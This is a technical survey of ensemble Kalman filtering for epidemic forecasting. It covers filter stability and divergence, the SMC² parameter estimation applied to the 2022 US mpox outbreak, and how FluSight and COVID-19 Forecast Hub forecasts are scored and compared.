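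Assuming that β changes slowly makes it possible to use many readings to estimate one value. If β is constant for two weeks, 14 daily readings of each series help to estimate it. A smooth curve with a few adjustable points or a random walk with small steps works in the same way. But the filter then attributes any faster change in β to the hidden compartments. Even when the assumption is correct, the data have to be good, because the difference between 0.15 and 0.18 points a day is small.

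Melhani and colleagues added β and the vaccination rate to the state and reported that the filter reconstructed both, but they did not prove that the augmented model is observable.

### Why observability is not enough for an ensemble

An ensemble filter has a further source of error, because it estimates its covariances from a limited number of runs. Del Moral and Tugaut (2016), in *On the stability and the uniform propagation of chaos properties*, found that in linear models, chance errors in the covariances can destroy the stabilising effect of the data, even if the model is observable and noise reaches every variable. If the ensemble has fewer members than the state has variables, the filter also never corrects some combinations of variables. The cholera filter for Haiti had 1,000 members for about 1,100 unknowns.

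Del Moral and Tugaut prove that the sampling error stays bounded for all time, and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the ensemble size, under two main conditions. The measurements must be equally informative about every direction of the state, and the model must damp errors by itself. A growing epidemic magnifies errors, so the theory doesn't guarantee bounded error during the rise of a wave, when forecasts matter most. Del Moral, Kurtzmann and Tugaut (2018), in *On the stability and the uniform propagation of chaos*, extended the analysis to an ensemble version of the EKF for nonlinear models, but their result also requires a strongly damped model.

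Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015), in *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters*, ask for less and prove less. They show that the ensemble stays within finite bounds, whatever its size, if the model on average pulls the measured quantities back from extreme values:

E|Hxₜ|² ≤ (1 − b)|Hxₜ₋₁|² + c, with b between 0 and 1

Here Hx is the measured part of the state, and b and c are constants. The whole ensemble stays bounded if the data include every variable; otherwise, the guarantee covers only the measured ones. For an epidemic filter that receives case counts, it would cover the predicted cases but not S or β. An ensemble can also stay bounded while being far from the truth.

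### Estimates that run off to infinity

In ordinary filter divergence the ensemble's values remain plausible, but in catastrophic filter divergence they grow until the computer can no longer represent them, even though the true state stays within normal limits. Kelly (2015), in *Data assimilation*, gives the example of the 40-variable toy atmosphere with every fifth variable measured. *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011) reports such blow-ups when very few variables were measured at frequent intervals, and none when every variable was measured.

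Gottwald and Majda (2013), in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, traced the failure in a five-variable version, with six ensemble members and accurate measurements of one variable:

1. The members line up until they span about two directions, although the model moves in about four. The filter loses track of the truth.
2. With so few directions left, the ensemble shows strong but false correlations between the measured variable and the others.
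3. Because the measurement error is small, the gain stays large. The update pushes the unmeasured variables to combinations of values that the model would never reach.
4. The equations pull these values back so fast that the computer's time step is too long to follow. The calculation overshoots, and the numbers explode.

The blow-ups came at random, about once in 3,300 updates in one setting. Larger measurement errors prevented them, although such errors make ordinary divergence worse. Using 400 ensemble members also prevented them, as did localisation, which removes correlations between distant variables. Shorter time steps made them rarer. Moderate inflation helped, but strong inflation made blow-ups much more frequent because it magnified the false correlations too. Gottwald and Majda saw similar behaviour with the EAKF. The EKF can also blow up. In *Low-rank statistical finite elements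 for scalable model-data synthesis* (2021), a simplified EKF for a simulation of spiral waves reached infinity after 23 time steps, and a different time-stepping method prevented this.

All of these examples come from physics and toy atmospheres. Wunrow and colleagues describe the ordinary kind of failure in epidemic filters. Most epidemic filters are unlikely to go through the chain of events in the toy atmosphere because they have few unknowns, large ensembles and noisy reports.

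Compartments are guaranteed not to exceed the population only if every run starts from valid numbers, and a Kalman update can make I negative. In the SIR example, an ensemble member with −1,000 infectious people would infect a negative number of people each day, so S would grow, which would make I more negative. Without further correction, S would reach infinity and I would reach minus infinity in about ten weeks.

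Modellers therefore use ad hoc rules to correct impossible values. The filters in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* reset negative values of S and I to zero, and the Haiti filter skipped corrections that would have produced impossible values. These rules keep the numbers finite, but the stability theorems do not cover filters that use them.

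Filters that cover many places are more vulnerable to false correlations. When the Haiti filter corrected only the compartments, it made wrong changes outside the peak area, the same kind of error as in the second and third steps above. The filter for 375 Chinese cities used each city's reports to correct only that city's compartments, which is a form of localisation.

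## Mpox in the United States, 2022: estimating fixed and changing parameters together

The Italian filter treated the transmission rate and the disease constants as known. Modellers knew neither when mpox (formerly monkeypox) began to spread in the United States in May 2022. The incubation period can last from 3 to 21 days and the infectious period from two to four weeks, and transmission changed as people altered their behaviour. Temfack and Wyse estimated the constants and the changing transmission rate β together from daily case counts. In their method, an outer layer estimates the constants, and an inner filter estimates the compartments and β.

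### Why one augmented state handles constants badly

Constant parameters that share an augmented state with β can freeze near an early estimate, or drift if the modeller gives them random steps. Suppose an infectious period of 18 days takes random steps of 5% a day and the reports contain little information about it. After 100 days, a typical ensemble member could have an infectious period anywhere from 11 to 30 days.

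A common compromise, which Liu and West published in 2001, pulls each value slightly towards the ensemble mean and adds just enough noise to restore the spread. When Temfack and Wyse tried it with 20,000 particles on a simulated epidemic, it consistently overestimated the recovery rate γ, probably because the pull towards the mean distorts the distribution.

A Kalman update can barely estimate some other constants, such as the volatility ν, which sets how fast β may change. Members with a high ν take larger steps both up and down, so on average they predict about as many cases as members with a low ν. The covariance between ν and the predicted cases is therefore close to zero, and so is the gain for ν. Stroud, Katzfuss and Wikle (2016), in *A Bayesian adaptive ensemble Kalman filter for sequential state and parameter estimation*, cite two earlier studies in which the augmented state failed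 for variance parameters for this kind of reason.

The error can be large. In *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 noisy readings of a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed level. An augmented EnKF with 25,000 members gave a volatility estimate that was off by a factor of about 2.4, averaged over 100 runs, while a two-layer filter with about the same computing time was almost exactly right.

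### A filter for every set of constants

The two-layer approach splits the problem with a rule of probability. If θ stands for the constants and x for the state,

p(x, θ | reports) = p(x | θ, reports) × p(θ | reports)

An ordinary filter can handle the first factor, because θ is fixed there. For the second, Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011), in *SMC^2*, proposed running many filters side by side, each with its own guess at the constants. The name SMC² refers to one particle method (sequential Monte Carlo) nested inside another. In the version for mpox, θ contains the rates α and γ, the volatility ν, the extra scatter φ in the reports and the starting value of β. The later values of β stay in the inner state and follow a random walk. The method works as follows:

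1. Draw 1,000 sets of constants from the prior. Give each set its own ensemble of 200 model runs.
2. Each day, run every ensemble forward and calculate how probable the new report was according to its forecast. Multiply the set's weight by this probability, and correct the ensemble with the report.
3. Calculate the effective sample size of the 1,000 weights. If it is at least 500, go on to the next day.
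4. If it is lower, resample the sets, as a particle filter does with its model runs.
5. Refresh the duplicates. For each one, propose new constants from a normal distribution fitted to the current sets, run a new filter with them from the first day to today, and accept or reject them by the rule of particle MCMC. Do this five times.

One report is rarely enough to tell which set is better. Suppose one set predicts 100 cases and another predicts 120, both with a total variance P + V of 1,500, and the health authority reports 130. The first set's weight falls to 77% of the second's. After ten reports with the same prediction errors and variance, it falls to 7%.

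The refresh in step 5 avoids both freezing and drift. New values restore variety, but the filter tests each one against the whole record, so the sets keep roughly the spread that the data support. The method can also estimate ν, because the likelihood is low when forecasts are too narrow or too wide.

The disadvantage is that the refresh takes a lot of computation. On day 60, it needs 60 million one-day runs of the model, the same number as 300 ordinary daily updates. The number of runs grows with the length of the record, so the method is sequential but not fully online, as Temfack and Wyse acknowledge. Golightly and colleagues reduced the work by first screening each proposal against the likelihoods of its nearest neighbours, but this cut the running time by only about 10% in their simplest test.

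### An ensemble Kalman filter on the inside

In the original SMC², each inner filter is a particle filter. Its likelihood estimate is noisy when few particles match a report, and this noise makes the refresh step reject good proposals. Temfack and Wyse replaced the particle filter with the perturbed-observation EnKF, which calculates the probability of a report from the mean m and variance P of the predicted cases, using the same Gaussian formula used to score each candidate β in the German counties.

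Drovandi, Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble MCMC*, had already made the same replacement in particle MCMC. Golightly and colleagues made it in SMC² independently of Temfack and Wyse. They cite a result that the EnKF's ensemble must grow in proportion to the number of variables, at least in one class of models, while a particle filter's must grow exponentially. This matters little for a six-variable SEIR model but would matter more for a model with many regions.

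The formula treats the forecast as Gaussian, and adding ensemble members does not remove the resulting bias. As the number of particles grows, the original SMC² approaches the exact posterior, but the EnKF version approaches a slightly different one. No general formula is known for the size of this difference in nonlinear models, so the evidence for the method comes from tests.

Estimating m and P from a limited number of members adds a second bias, which on average makes the formula overstate the probability of surprising reports. With 200 members, the effect is about 6% for a report three standard deviations from the forecast and well under 1% for one a single standard deviation away. With ten members it would be far larger. Temfack and Wyse therefore use a corrected density that Ghurye and Olkin published in 1969. This density removes the bias if the forecast is Gaussian, and with one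 report a day it requires at least five members.

### An observation variance that follows the count

A fixed observation error variance V is too large for quiet weeks or too small for the peak. In this method, V is the average over the ensemble of the variance that each member's own prediction implies:

V = average of [ρZᵢ + φ(ρZᵢ)²], but at least 0.1

With φ = 0.04, this gives 532 for the five members in the worked example, which predicted 60 to 140 cases. The example used 500, the value at their mean of 100 cases. The average over members is higher because the squared term gives more weight to large predictions.

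The term with φ matters most at high counts. With φ = 0.02, the value the filter later estimated from the mpox data, the standard deviation is 2.3 for 5 expected cases, 10 for 50 and 60 for 400. A Poisson distribution would give 2.2, 7 and 20. The standard deviation never drops below √0.02, or 14%, of the expected count. Wunrow and colleagues had chosen the same figure by trial for COVID-19 in Manhattan.

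### Three simulated epidemics

Temfack and Wyse compared the two inner filters on simulated epidemics in a population of 500,000, with 1,000 sets of constants and 200 members or particles each. In the first epidemic, β surged and later recovered a little. The second had a long, slow decline like that of mpox, and the third had several waves. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Simulated epidemic | Time, particle filter inside | Time, EnKF inside | Mean error in Re, particle filter | Mean error in Re, EnKF |
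|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge and mild resurgence, 60 days | 2,277 s | 467 s | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Long decline, 100 days | 3,929 s | 639 s | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Several waves, 100 days | 3,766 s | 543 s | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The EnKF version was five to seven times faster, with similar errors in Re, β and the daily infections. Both versions used ensembles of the same size, so the speedup probably comes from skipping the daily resampling inside every filter and from fewer refreshes. A particle MCMC run on the first epidemic took about three hours and gave nearly the same final estimates as the EnKF version.

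The methods differed most in their estimates of ν, which diverged slightly in the second and third epidemics. One would expect the Gaussian approximation to affect ν in particular, because ν affects the width and shape of the forecast more than its mean. The difference did not noticeably distort the estimated β. Increasing the ensemble from 50 to 800 members barely changed the estimates of α and γ, but raised the running time for the first epidemic from 271 to 1,320 seconds.

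The agreement between the methods is more convincing than their accuracy. An average error of 0.3 in Re is too large to tell whether an epidemic with a true Re of 1.1 is growing, though part of the error probably comes from the first weeks, when different combinations of β, α and γ produce the same case curve. The tests were also generous, because the prior put the starting β within 0.02 of its true value, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the researchers gave the filter an almost exact starting number of infectious people. When they lowered the reporting fraction to as little as 50%, they gave the filter the correct fraction. The general pattern of the estimates held up, but the researchers did not test how a wrong fraction would affect it.

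### What the mpox counts revealed

The data are the daily confirmed cases that the CDC reported from 6 May to 31 December 2022. With a Poisson distribution for the daily counts, the estimates were unstable and the sets of constants degenerated. At 400 cases a day, a Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of 20, so the filter would treat an ordinary fluctuation of 60 as a change in transmission. Using a negative binomial distribution solved the problem, and using weekly totals made the Poisson assumption more plausible.

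| Quantity | Prior | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation period 1/α | 3 to 21 days, centred on a rate of 1/7 per day | 5.3 days (4.6–6.2) |
| Infectious period 1/γ | 14 to 28 days | 18.2 days (15.2–22.2) |
| Daily volatility ν of log β | 0 to 0.3 | 0.072 (0.055–0.094) |
| Extra scatter φ | 0 to 0.05 | 0.020 (0.016–0.025) |

The reports clearly moved the incubation period, and the result agrees with early estimates from patient data. The infectious period is less certain than its interval suggests. The prior ruled out anything outside 14 to 28 days, and the estimated recovery rate of 0.055 per day lies almost in the middle of the allowed range. This matters for Re, because the reports mainly show the growth rate r, and in an SEIR model that is growing steadily

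Re = (1 + r/α) (1 + r/γ)

With r = 0.05 per day and an incubation period of 5.3 days, Re is 2.2 if people are infectious for 14 days and 3.0 if they are infectious for 28.

The estimated Re stayed above 1 early in the outbreak, fell after the national emergency declaration and settled below 1. The timing is weak evidence that the declaration caused the fall, because the model leaves out reporting delays and every estimated change in transmission therefore comes too late. The EnKF and particle versions gave very similar results, but the EnKF version took about 16 minutes of computing time and the particle version nearly two and a half hours.

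### Forecasts with β held fixed

Starting from each of nine dates between August and November, Temfack and Wyse forecast the next 14 days with β fixed at its last estimated value. They compared these forecasts with those of an autoregressive model, which predicts each day's count as a constant plus a weighted sum of the preceding counts and does not model how the disease spreads. The table shows the average error in daily cases and the share of the 14 counts that fell inside the 95% range.

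| Forecast from | Error, SEIR with EnKF | Error, autoregressive | Coverage, SEIR with EnKF | Coverage, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 230.6 | 204.2 | 43% | 57% |
| 18 August | 78.5 | 52.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 September | 41.2 | 30.8 | 86% | 93% |
| 15 September | 25.4 | 41.2 | 100% | 79% |
| 29 September | 10.7 | 15.2 | 100% | 86% |
| 13 October | 7.8 | 18.3 | 100% | 79% |
| 27 October | 5.2 | 7.5 | 100% | 86% |
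| 10 November | 4.6 | 7.3 | 100% | 64% |
| 24 November | 3.9 | 5.9 | 93% | 57% |

The simple model did better on the first three dates, around and just after the peak, and the SEIR model did better on the other six. The weighted interval score, which evaluates the whole range of a forecast as well as its centre, ranks the two models the same way on every date. Both models missed the turning point in early August.

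The SEIR model did badly there because a fixed β means a nearly fixed growth rate, unless the susceptible share falls noticeably within two weeks. A forecast made while cases are rising will therefore keep rising. If the growth rate is wrong by ε per day, the forecast is wrong by a factor of e^(εh) after h days. Suppose the filter estimates that cases are steady at 400 a day, but transmission has dropped and cases are falling by 2% a day. After 14 days there are 302 cases a day, so the forecast is 32% too high. After 28 days there are 228, and it is 75% too high.

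With the estimated mpox constants, an error of 0.02 per day in the growth rate corresponds to an error of about 0.5 in Re near the threshold. Overestimating Re by 0.3, the average error in the simulated tests, would make the forecast about 19% too high after two weeks. The error grows faster if transmission is still falling after the forecast begins. If the forecast keeps a growth rate that was correct at the start while the true rate drops by 0.003 every day, it will be 34% too high after 14 days and more than three times the true value after 28.

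Holding β fixed also makes the forecast ranges too narrow. The method's estimate of ν implies that β typically changes by a factor of about 1.3 in two weeks, up or down, but the ranges leave this out. In the forecast from 4 August, only 6 of the following 14 counts fell inside the 95% range. From mid-September on, transmission was steadier and holding β fixed did little harm. The ranges may even have been too wide by then, since they contained every count in five of the last six windows. Temfack and Wyse's later model of COVID-19 in four Irish age groups carries the uncertainty about transmission into the forecast, and the ranges widen with every day ahead.

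An autoregressive model follows the latest counts directly, so it flattens soon after they do. Temfack and Wyse found something similar in a related study, where a purely statistical model of how cases trigger further cases outperformed a stochastic SEIR model during abrupt changes. Beating the autoregressive model later in the outbreak is a modest achievement, however. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* compared several statistical models on the 2022–2023 mpox epidemic, and a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve through the counts, did best on the CDC's US data.

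All nine forecasts used the final version of the data. A forecaster in August 2022 would have had incomplete counts for the latest days and would not have known that the Poisson model failed on the full record.

### Very low counts

The method is least suited to the beginning and end of an outbreak. If every ensemble member predicts 0.5 cases a day, a Poisson distribution makes zero cases twice as likely as one. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance makes them equally likely and puts about a quarter of its probability on negative counts. It also makes a day with three cases less than a tenth as likely as the Poisson does, so one such day could wrongly eliminate good sets of constants.

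The minimum of 0.1 for V prevents the most severe errors of this kind. If the members predicted 0.01 cases a day and V were also 0.01, the filter would treat a single new case as practically impossible. But the minimum then makes V ten times the Poisson variance, so the filter overestimates the uncertainty. For such data, Temfack and Wyse instead suggest the lifebelt particle filter, which is designed for low counts.

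Even with a better likelihood, the method could not estimate the probability that an outbreak is over, because only β changes at random in the model and the compartments follow the SEIR equations exactly. When Re is below 1, the number of infectious people keeps falling, even to fractions of a person, but never reaches zero.

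## How these forecasts compare with other methods

Temfack and Wyse compared their mpox forecasts with those of a single statistical model, which they ran themselves on the final version of the data. Most studies of epidemic filters make a similar comparison. Shared forecasting exercises are a harder test, because many teams predict the same numbers before anyone knows them and the organiser scores every forecast with the same formula. The longest-running is FluSight, an influenza challenge that the CDC has organised since 2013. A team using data assimilation won the first round, but the results of later rounds have been much less clear.

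### FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

For the first several seasons of the FluSight challenge, teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness (ILI), as reported by ILINet, a CDC network of thousands of outpatient practices. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes the challenge's format by 2017–18. Every week, each team gave probabilities for seven targets in ten regions and the whole country: the ILI percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season starts, the peak week and the height of the peak.

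Since 2021–22, the target has been the weekly number of people admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed influenza, nationally and by state. Teams submit 23 percentiles for each number. The exercise is still running, and CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) has forecasts up to 19 December 2026.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in 2020, works in a similar way. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*). Both exercises also combine the different teams' submissions into an ensemble forecast. This section calls it the combined forecast, because "ensemble" can also mean the set of runs inside one filter.

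### Two ways to score a forecast

In the ILI seasons, each team divided its probability among ranges of possible values. Each forecast was scored by the logarithm of the probability the team had given to the range containing the true value and a few neighbouring ranges. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. For example, a model that gave the right outcome probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 in three successive weeks scores the cube root of 0.08, which is 0.43. A single confident miss lowers the score a lot. If the middle probability had been 0.01, the score would have been 0.16.

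For hospital admissions, the CDC uses the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. Take a prediction interval from l to u that should contain the true value y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

With K intervals and a median m, the full score is

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) IS_αₖ] / (K + ½)

FluSight's 23 percentiles make 11 intervals and a median. Two intervals are enough to show how the score works. Suppose a state reports 130 admissions and four models all had a median of 100:

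| 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| None: the single number 100 | None: the single number 100 | 30.0 |
| 95–105 | 85–115 | 23.3 |
| 80–120 | 50–150 | 15.0 |
| 50–150 | 0–250 | 18.5 |

A forecast without any spread scores its absolute error. The third forecast does best because it is honest about its uncertainty without being vague.

The WIS has the same units as the forecast, so California and Texas dominate a plain average over states. Evaluators therefore often use the relative WIS, which compares a model's score with that of a baseline. The FluSight baseline carries last week's number forward, with a spread based on past weekly changes. A relative WIS below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline.

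### Filters in the early influenza seasons

Nine teams completed the *Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge*, and two of them used a compartmental model with data assimilation. Shaman's Columbia group, which had forecast 108 cities the winter before, won the $75,000 prize. The judges also gave points for clear methods and regional coverage, so the win only partly reflects accuracy (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016).

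All the forecasters had trouble predicting the peak. On 2 January, with data up to the week before the peak, only 2 of the 13 forecasts put it within a week of the correct date. By 30 January, a month after the peak, 11 did.

The 2015–16 season is more informative because *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) gives scores and short descriptions for all 14 models. The table shows national scores for some of them, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

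| Forecast | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined guesses of many volunteers | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Weighted mix of ten statistical models | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Kalman filter on a typical past influenza curve | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Simple average of all submitted models | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
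| Columbia filters, variable scaling of the data | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Average of past seasons | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Columbia filters, fixed scaling of the data | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| SIRS model with EnKF and weather data | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The better of the two Columbia entries ranked second, behind the volunteers, when forecasting one week ahead, but four weeks ahead it did worse than an average of past seasons. Neither entry did well on the peak week, which the group's system was originally built to forecast. They scored 0.015 and 0.031, compared with 0.054 for a forecast based on past seasons alone. The season peaked unusually late, in week 10, and nearly all the models predicted its peak week poorly.

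Across all regions, the nine statistical models generally beat the five mechanistic ones, and the difference was significant for the peak week and for forecasts two to four weeks ahead. Returning teams were also significantly more accurate than new ones, which suggests that experience helped.

Rankings from a single season are unreliable, however. Reich and colleagues compared 21 models over seven past seasons, and ten of them beat the model with the best overall average in at least one season. According to Contagion's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*, the detailed comparison found no substantial difference between mechanistic and statistical models.

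For 2017–18, a severe and unusual season, the researchers combined the 21 models, with weights based on past accuracy. The combined forecast scored 0.337, higher than any of its component models and higher than the simple average of all the models submitted to the CDC, which scored 0.321. But four to six weeks before the peak, it assigned a probability of only about 0.05 to the peak's eventual height.

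### Hospital admissions since 2021

Many flu forecasting models have failed to beat a baseline that repeats last week's number. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models beat it in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that 19 of 28 did in 2023–24.

The combined forecast, which is the median of the teams' forecasts, is much more dependable, and in 2023–24 it beat 27 of the 28 models. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored it over three seasons and also tried six versions that gave more weight to recently accurate models. The table shows the average WIS for states and territories.

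| Season | Baseline | Median of all models | Best of six weighted versions | Coverage of the median's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 85 | 62 | 54 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 57 | 43 | 40 | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 125 | 75 | 72 | 91% |

The median's score was 25% to 40% lower than the baseline's. The best weighted version did slightly better, but which version was best changed from season to season, and nobody could have picked it in advance. Frutos and colleagues therefore suggest that the simple median may remain the preferred choice for now.

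Machine-learning models have had mixed results. In 2023–24, only UMass-flusion beat the combined forecast. It combines gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, with an autoregressive model and learns from several data sources. Influpaint adapts image-generating diffusion models, treating future weeks as the missing part of a picture. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24, with a relative WIS of 1.10, and that its 90% ranges contained only 72% of the outcomes. After changes to its training data and algorithm, it ranked first of 36 in 2024–25 by average WIS but 11th by relative WIS.

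*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) describes another data-driven model that did badly that season. The model learns how a system evolves from time-delayed copies of its past values. It forecast the start and end of the season well but overshot the peak so much that it finished behind the baseline.

Different evaluations of the 2024–25 season rank different models first. The season summary by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, puts a model called PSI-PROF first with an average WIS of 128.6, ahead of Delphi's own entry at 139.7 and the combined forecast at 140.8. Influpaint's first place probably comes from an evaluation that covered different models, weeks and places.

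Less evidence is available for 2025–26. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026) mentions that accuracy again dropped when admissions changed quickly. The forecast charts that CDC (2026) published in May include Google's model, Google_SAI-FluEns, but they don't give accuracy scores.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the seasons when teams forecast influenza-like illness (ILI), but there was no consistent difference in the seasons when they forecast hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, significantly so in four seasons, though weaker teams dropping out could also explain this.

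### Is it the filter, the model or the data?

These rankings don't show how much data assimilation contributes. *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* cites an older classification that treats data assimilation as a separate class, but the CDC's categories for 2023–24 do not. The CDC sorted models by keywords in the teams' descriptions, such as "SEIR" or "renewal" for mechanistic models. "Bayesian" counted as artificial intelligence or machine learning, so a compartmental model with a Bayesian filter could fall into two categories, and neither category would show that it used a filter.

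The 2015–16 scores suggest that the weakness of the Columbia entries at longer leads came from their models' projections rather than their filters. The third-place entry used a Kalman filter with no transmission model. Its forecast step followed a typical influenza curve from past seasons, and it lost little accuracy between one and four weeks. The Columbia entries also used filters, but with SIR-type models, and their scores fell steeply. The comparison is imperfect because the third-place entry also used Twitter and Wikipedia data.

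The treatment of the data made an even larger difference. Both Columbia entries combined the same four compartmental models with the same three filters. The entry with a fixed scaling factor and real-time ILI measures had an average score of 0.24, and the one with a variable factor and inferred ILI measures had 0.54. That gap is wider than the one between the better entry and the best model in the challenge.

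The algorithm used to fit a compartmental model also affects its forecasts, even without a filter. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, fitted the same models to the same epidemics by least squares and by MCMC. On real outbreaks, MCMC with flat priors tended to forecast better before the peak and least squares after it.

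Real-time forecasts also have to use the newest count, which is often incomplete, a problem that retrospective studies avoid. The size of the problem depends on the data source. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that 83% of the updates to state admission counts in 2022–23 changed them by fewer than ten admissions. A change of nine admissions would be small for Texas but large for a state with 20 admissions a week.

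Additional data can partly make up for late reports, although the gains are usually small. In 2015–16, models that used only ILINet generally beat those that added other sources. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* describes a controlled experiment that accounted for data revisions and found only limited gains from internet data. Emergency-department visits look more useful for forecasting admissions, as they improved Delphi's model more than search data or wastewater measurements did.

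*Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models*, a 2026 preprint, measured several of these effects in one system that forecast North Carolina admissions four weeks ahead over eight past seasons. Training the model on earlier seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding emergency-department visits improved it by another 5.3%. Modeling separate influenza subtypes and immunity carried over between seasons improved it little or not at all. A simplified version ranked among the top performers in FluSight in 2025–26. "Assimilation" in the title mainly means using an extra data source, so the results are stronger evidence for using richer data than for using a particular filter.

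### How quickly the benefit fades

*Combining data assimilation of states and parameters* (*One Health*, 2025) compares the same kind of model with and without an EnKF that corrects both the state and the parameters. The filter cut the average error of one-day forecasts by more than 50% and of seven-day forecasts by about 15%. A simple model with the filter also beat more complex models without it.

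A rough calculation shows how a benefit can shrink this fast. Suppose that assimilation removes a typical error of 20% in the current number of infections. It can't remove errors from changes that have not happened yet, and suppose these typically amount to 10% after one day and 32% after a week. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Lead | Error without assimilation | Error with assimilation | Reduction |
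|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22% | 10% | 55% |
| 7 days | 38% | 32% | 15% |

The filter removes the same amount of error in both rows, but after a week much more of the error comes from not knowing the future. These numbers are invented to match the study's pattern, and the real errors may combine differently.

FluSight forecasts extend up to three weeks past the current week, and the filter has probably lost much of its advantage at most of those lead times. That advantage is also measured against a model that isn't corrected with new data. An autoregressive model or the FluSight baseline starts from the latest count, so it already has much of the benefit that assimilation gives a compartmental model.

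### Projecting transmission six months ahead

If the future transmission rate causes most of the error, a better forecast has to account for how transmission will change. Yang and Shaman (2023), in *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, tried three ways of doing this when forecasting weekly cases and deaths in ten US states for the next 26 weeks.

The first, deflation, narrows the ensemble's spread, whereas inflation widens it. A long forecast needs a wide starting ensemble because nobody knows the properties of the next variant. But some members then produce large outbreaks too early, which use up the susceptible population in those members and rule out a later wave. Yang and Shaman therefore multiplied the covariance of the state variables by 0.9 during the forecast and left the mean unchanged. One such step reduces the standard deviation by 5%. Applied every week, with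 nothing else changing the spread, it would reduce the standard deviation to about a quarter of its initial value in 26 weeks.

To account for new variants, the researchers also added rules that raise susceptibility and transmissibility in small steps after a large local wave and at times of year when much of the world tends to have one. They varied transmission over the year with a seasonal curve based on humidity and temperature, whose parameters they had estimated from influenza.

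| Change to the forecast | Gain in log score, cases | Gain in log score, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deflation by 0.9 | 34–43% | 13–17% |
| Rules for new variants | 17–34% | 3–8% |
| All three strategies together | 64% | 38% |

The variant rules made almost no difference in the winter of 2020–21, before the major variants, but raised the log score for cases by up to 119% in the Delta wave. Seasonality helped from mid-October to mid-April but made forecasts worse in the summers of 2021 and 2022, when new variants caused waves out of season. Deflation sometimes narrowed the ensemble so much that it gave the true peak week zero probability. The researchers did not test deflation factors below 0.9.

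Yang and Shaman measured the gains against the same system without the three strategies, not against a statistical model. They wrote the variant rules after seeing Alpha, Delta and Omicron, which makes the retrospective test easier than real forecasting. Their real-time forecasts from October 2022 are better evidence. They predicted many infections but fewer deaths than in earlier waves, and six months later they found the forecasts generally accurate.

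### Bending a statistical forecast

Gibson and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They started from statistical models, which have no concept of running out of susceptible people, and added that one effect. Their method, epimodulation, multiplies each forecast value ŷ by a factor that shrinks as predicted cases accumulate:

ỹ = ŷ × exp(−θ × sum of the forecast values so far)

If admissions are growing 20% a week, a statistical model might forecast 100, 120, 144 and 173 admissions for the next four weeks. With θ = 0.001, the corrected forecasts flatten to 90, 96, 100 and 101. The method sets θ to the value that would have improved earlier forecasts.

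The researchers applied this to three standard statistical models. The table shows the average reduction in absolute error for each, calculated from their results.

| Disease | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead | Around the largest peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 admissions | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| Influenza admissions | 11% | 23% | 25% |

It also improved the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. All these tests were retrospective. The gain grows with lead time, as expected if the loss of susceptible people matters more over several weeks.

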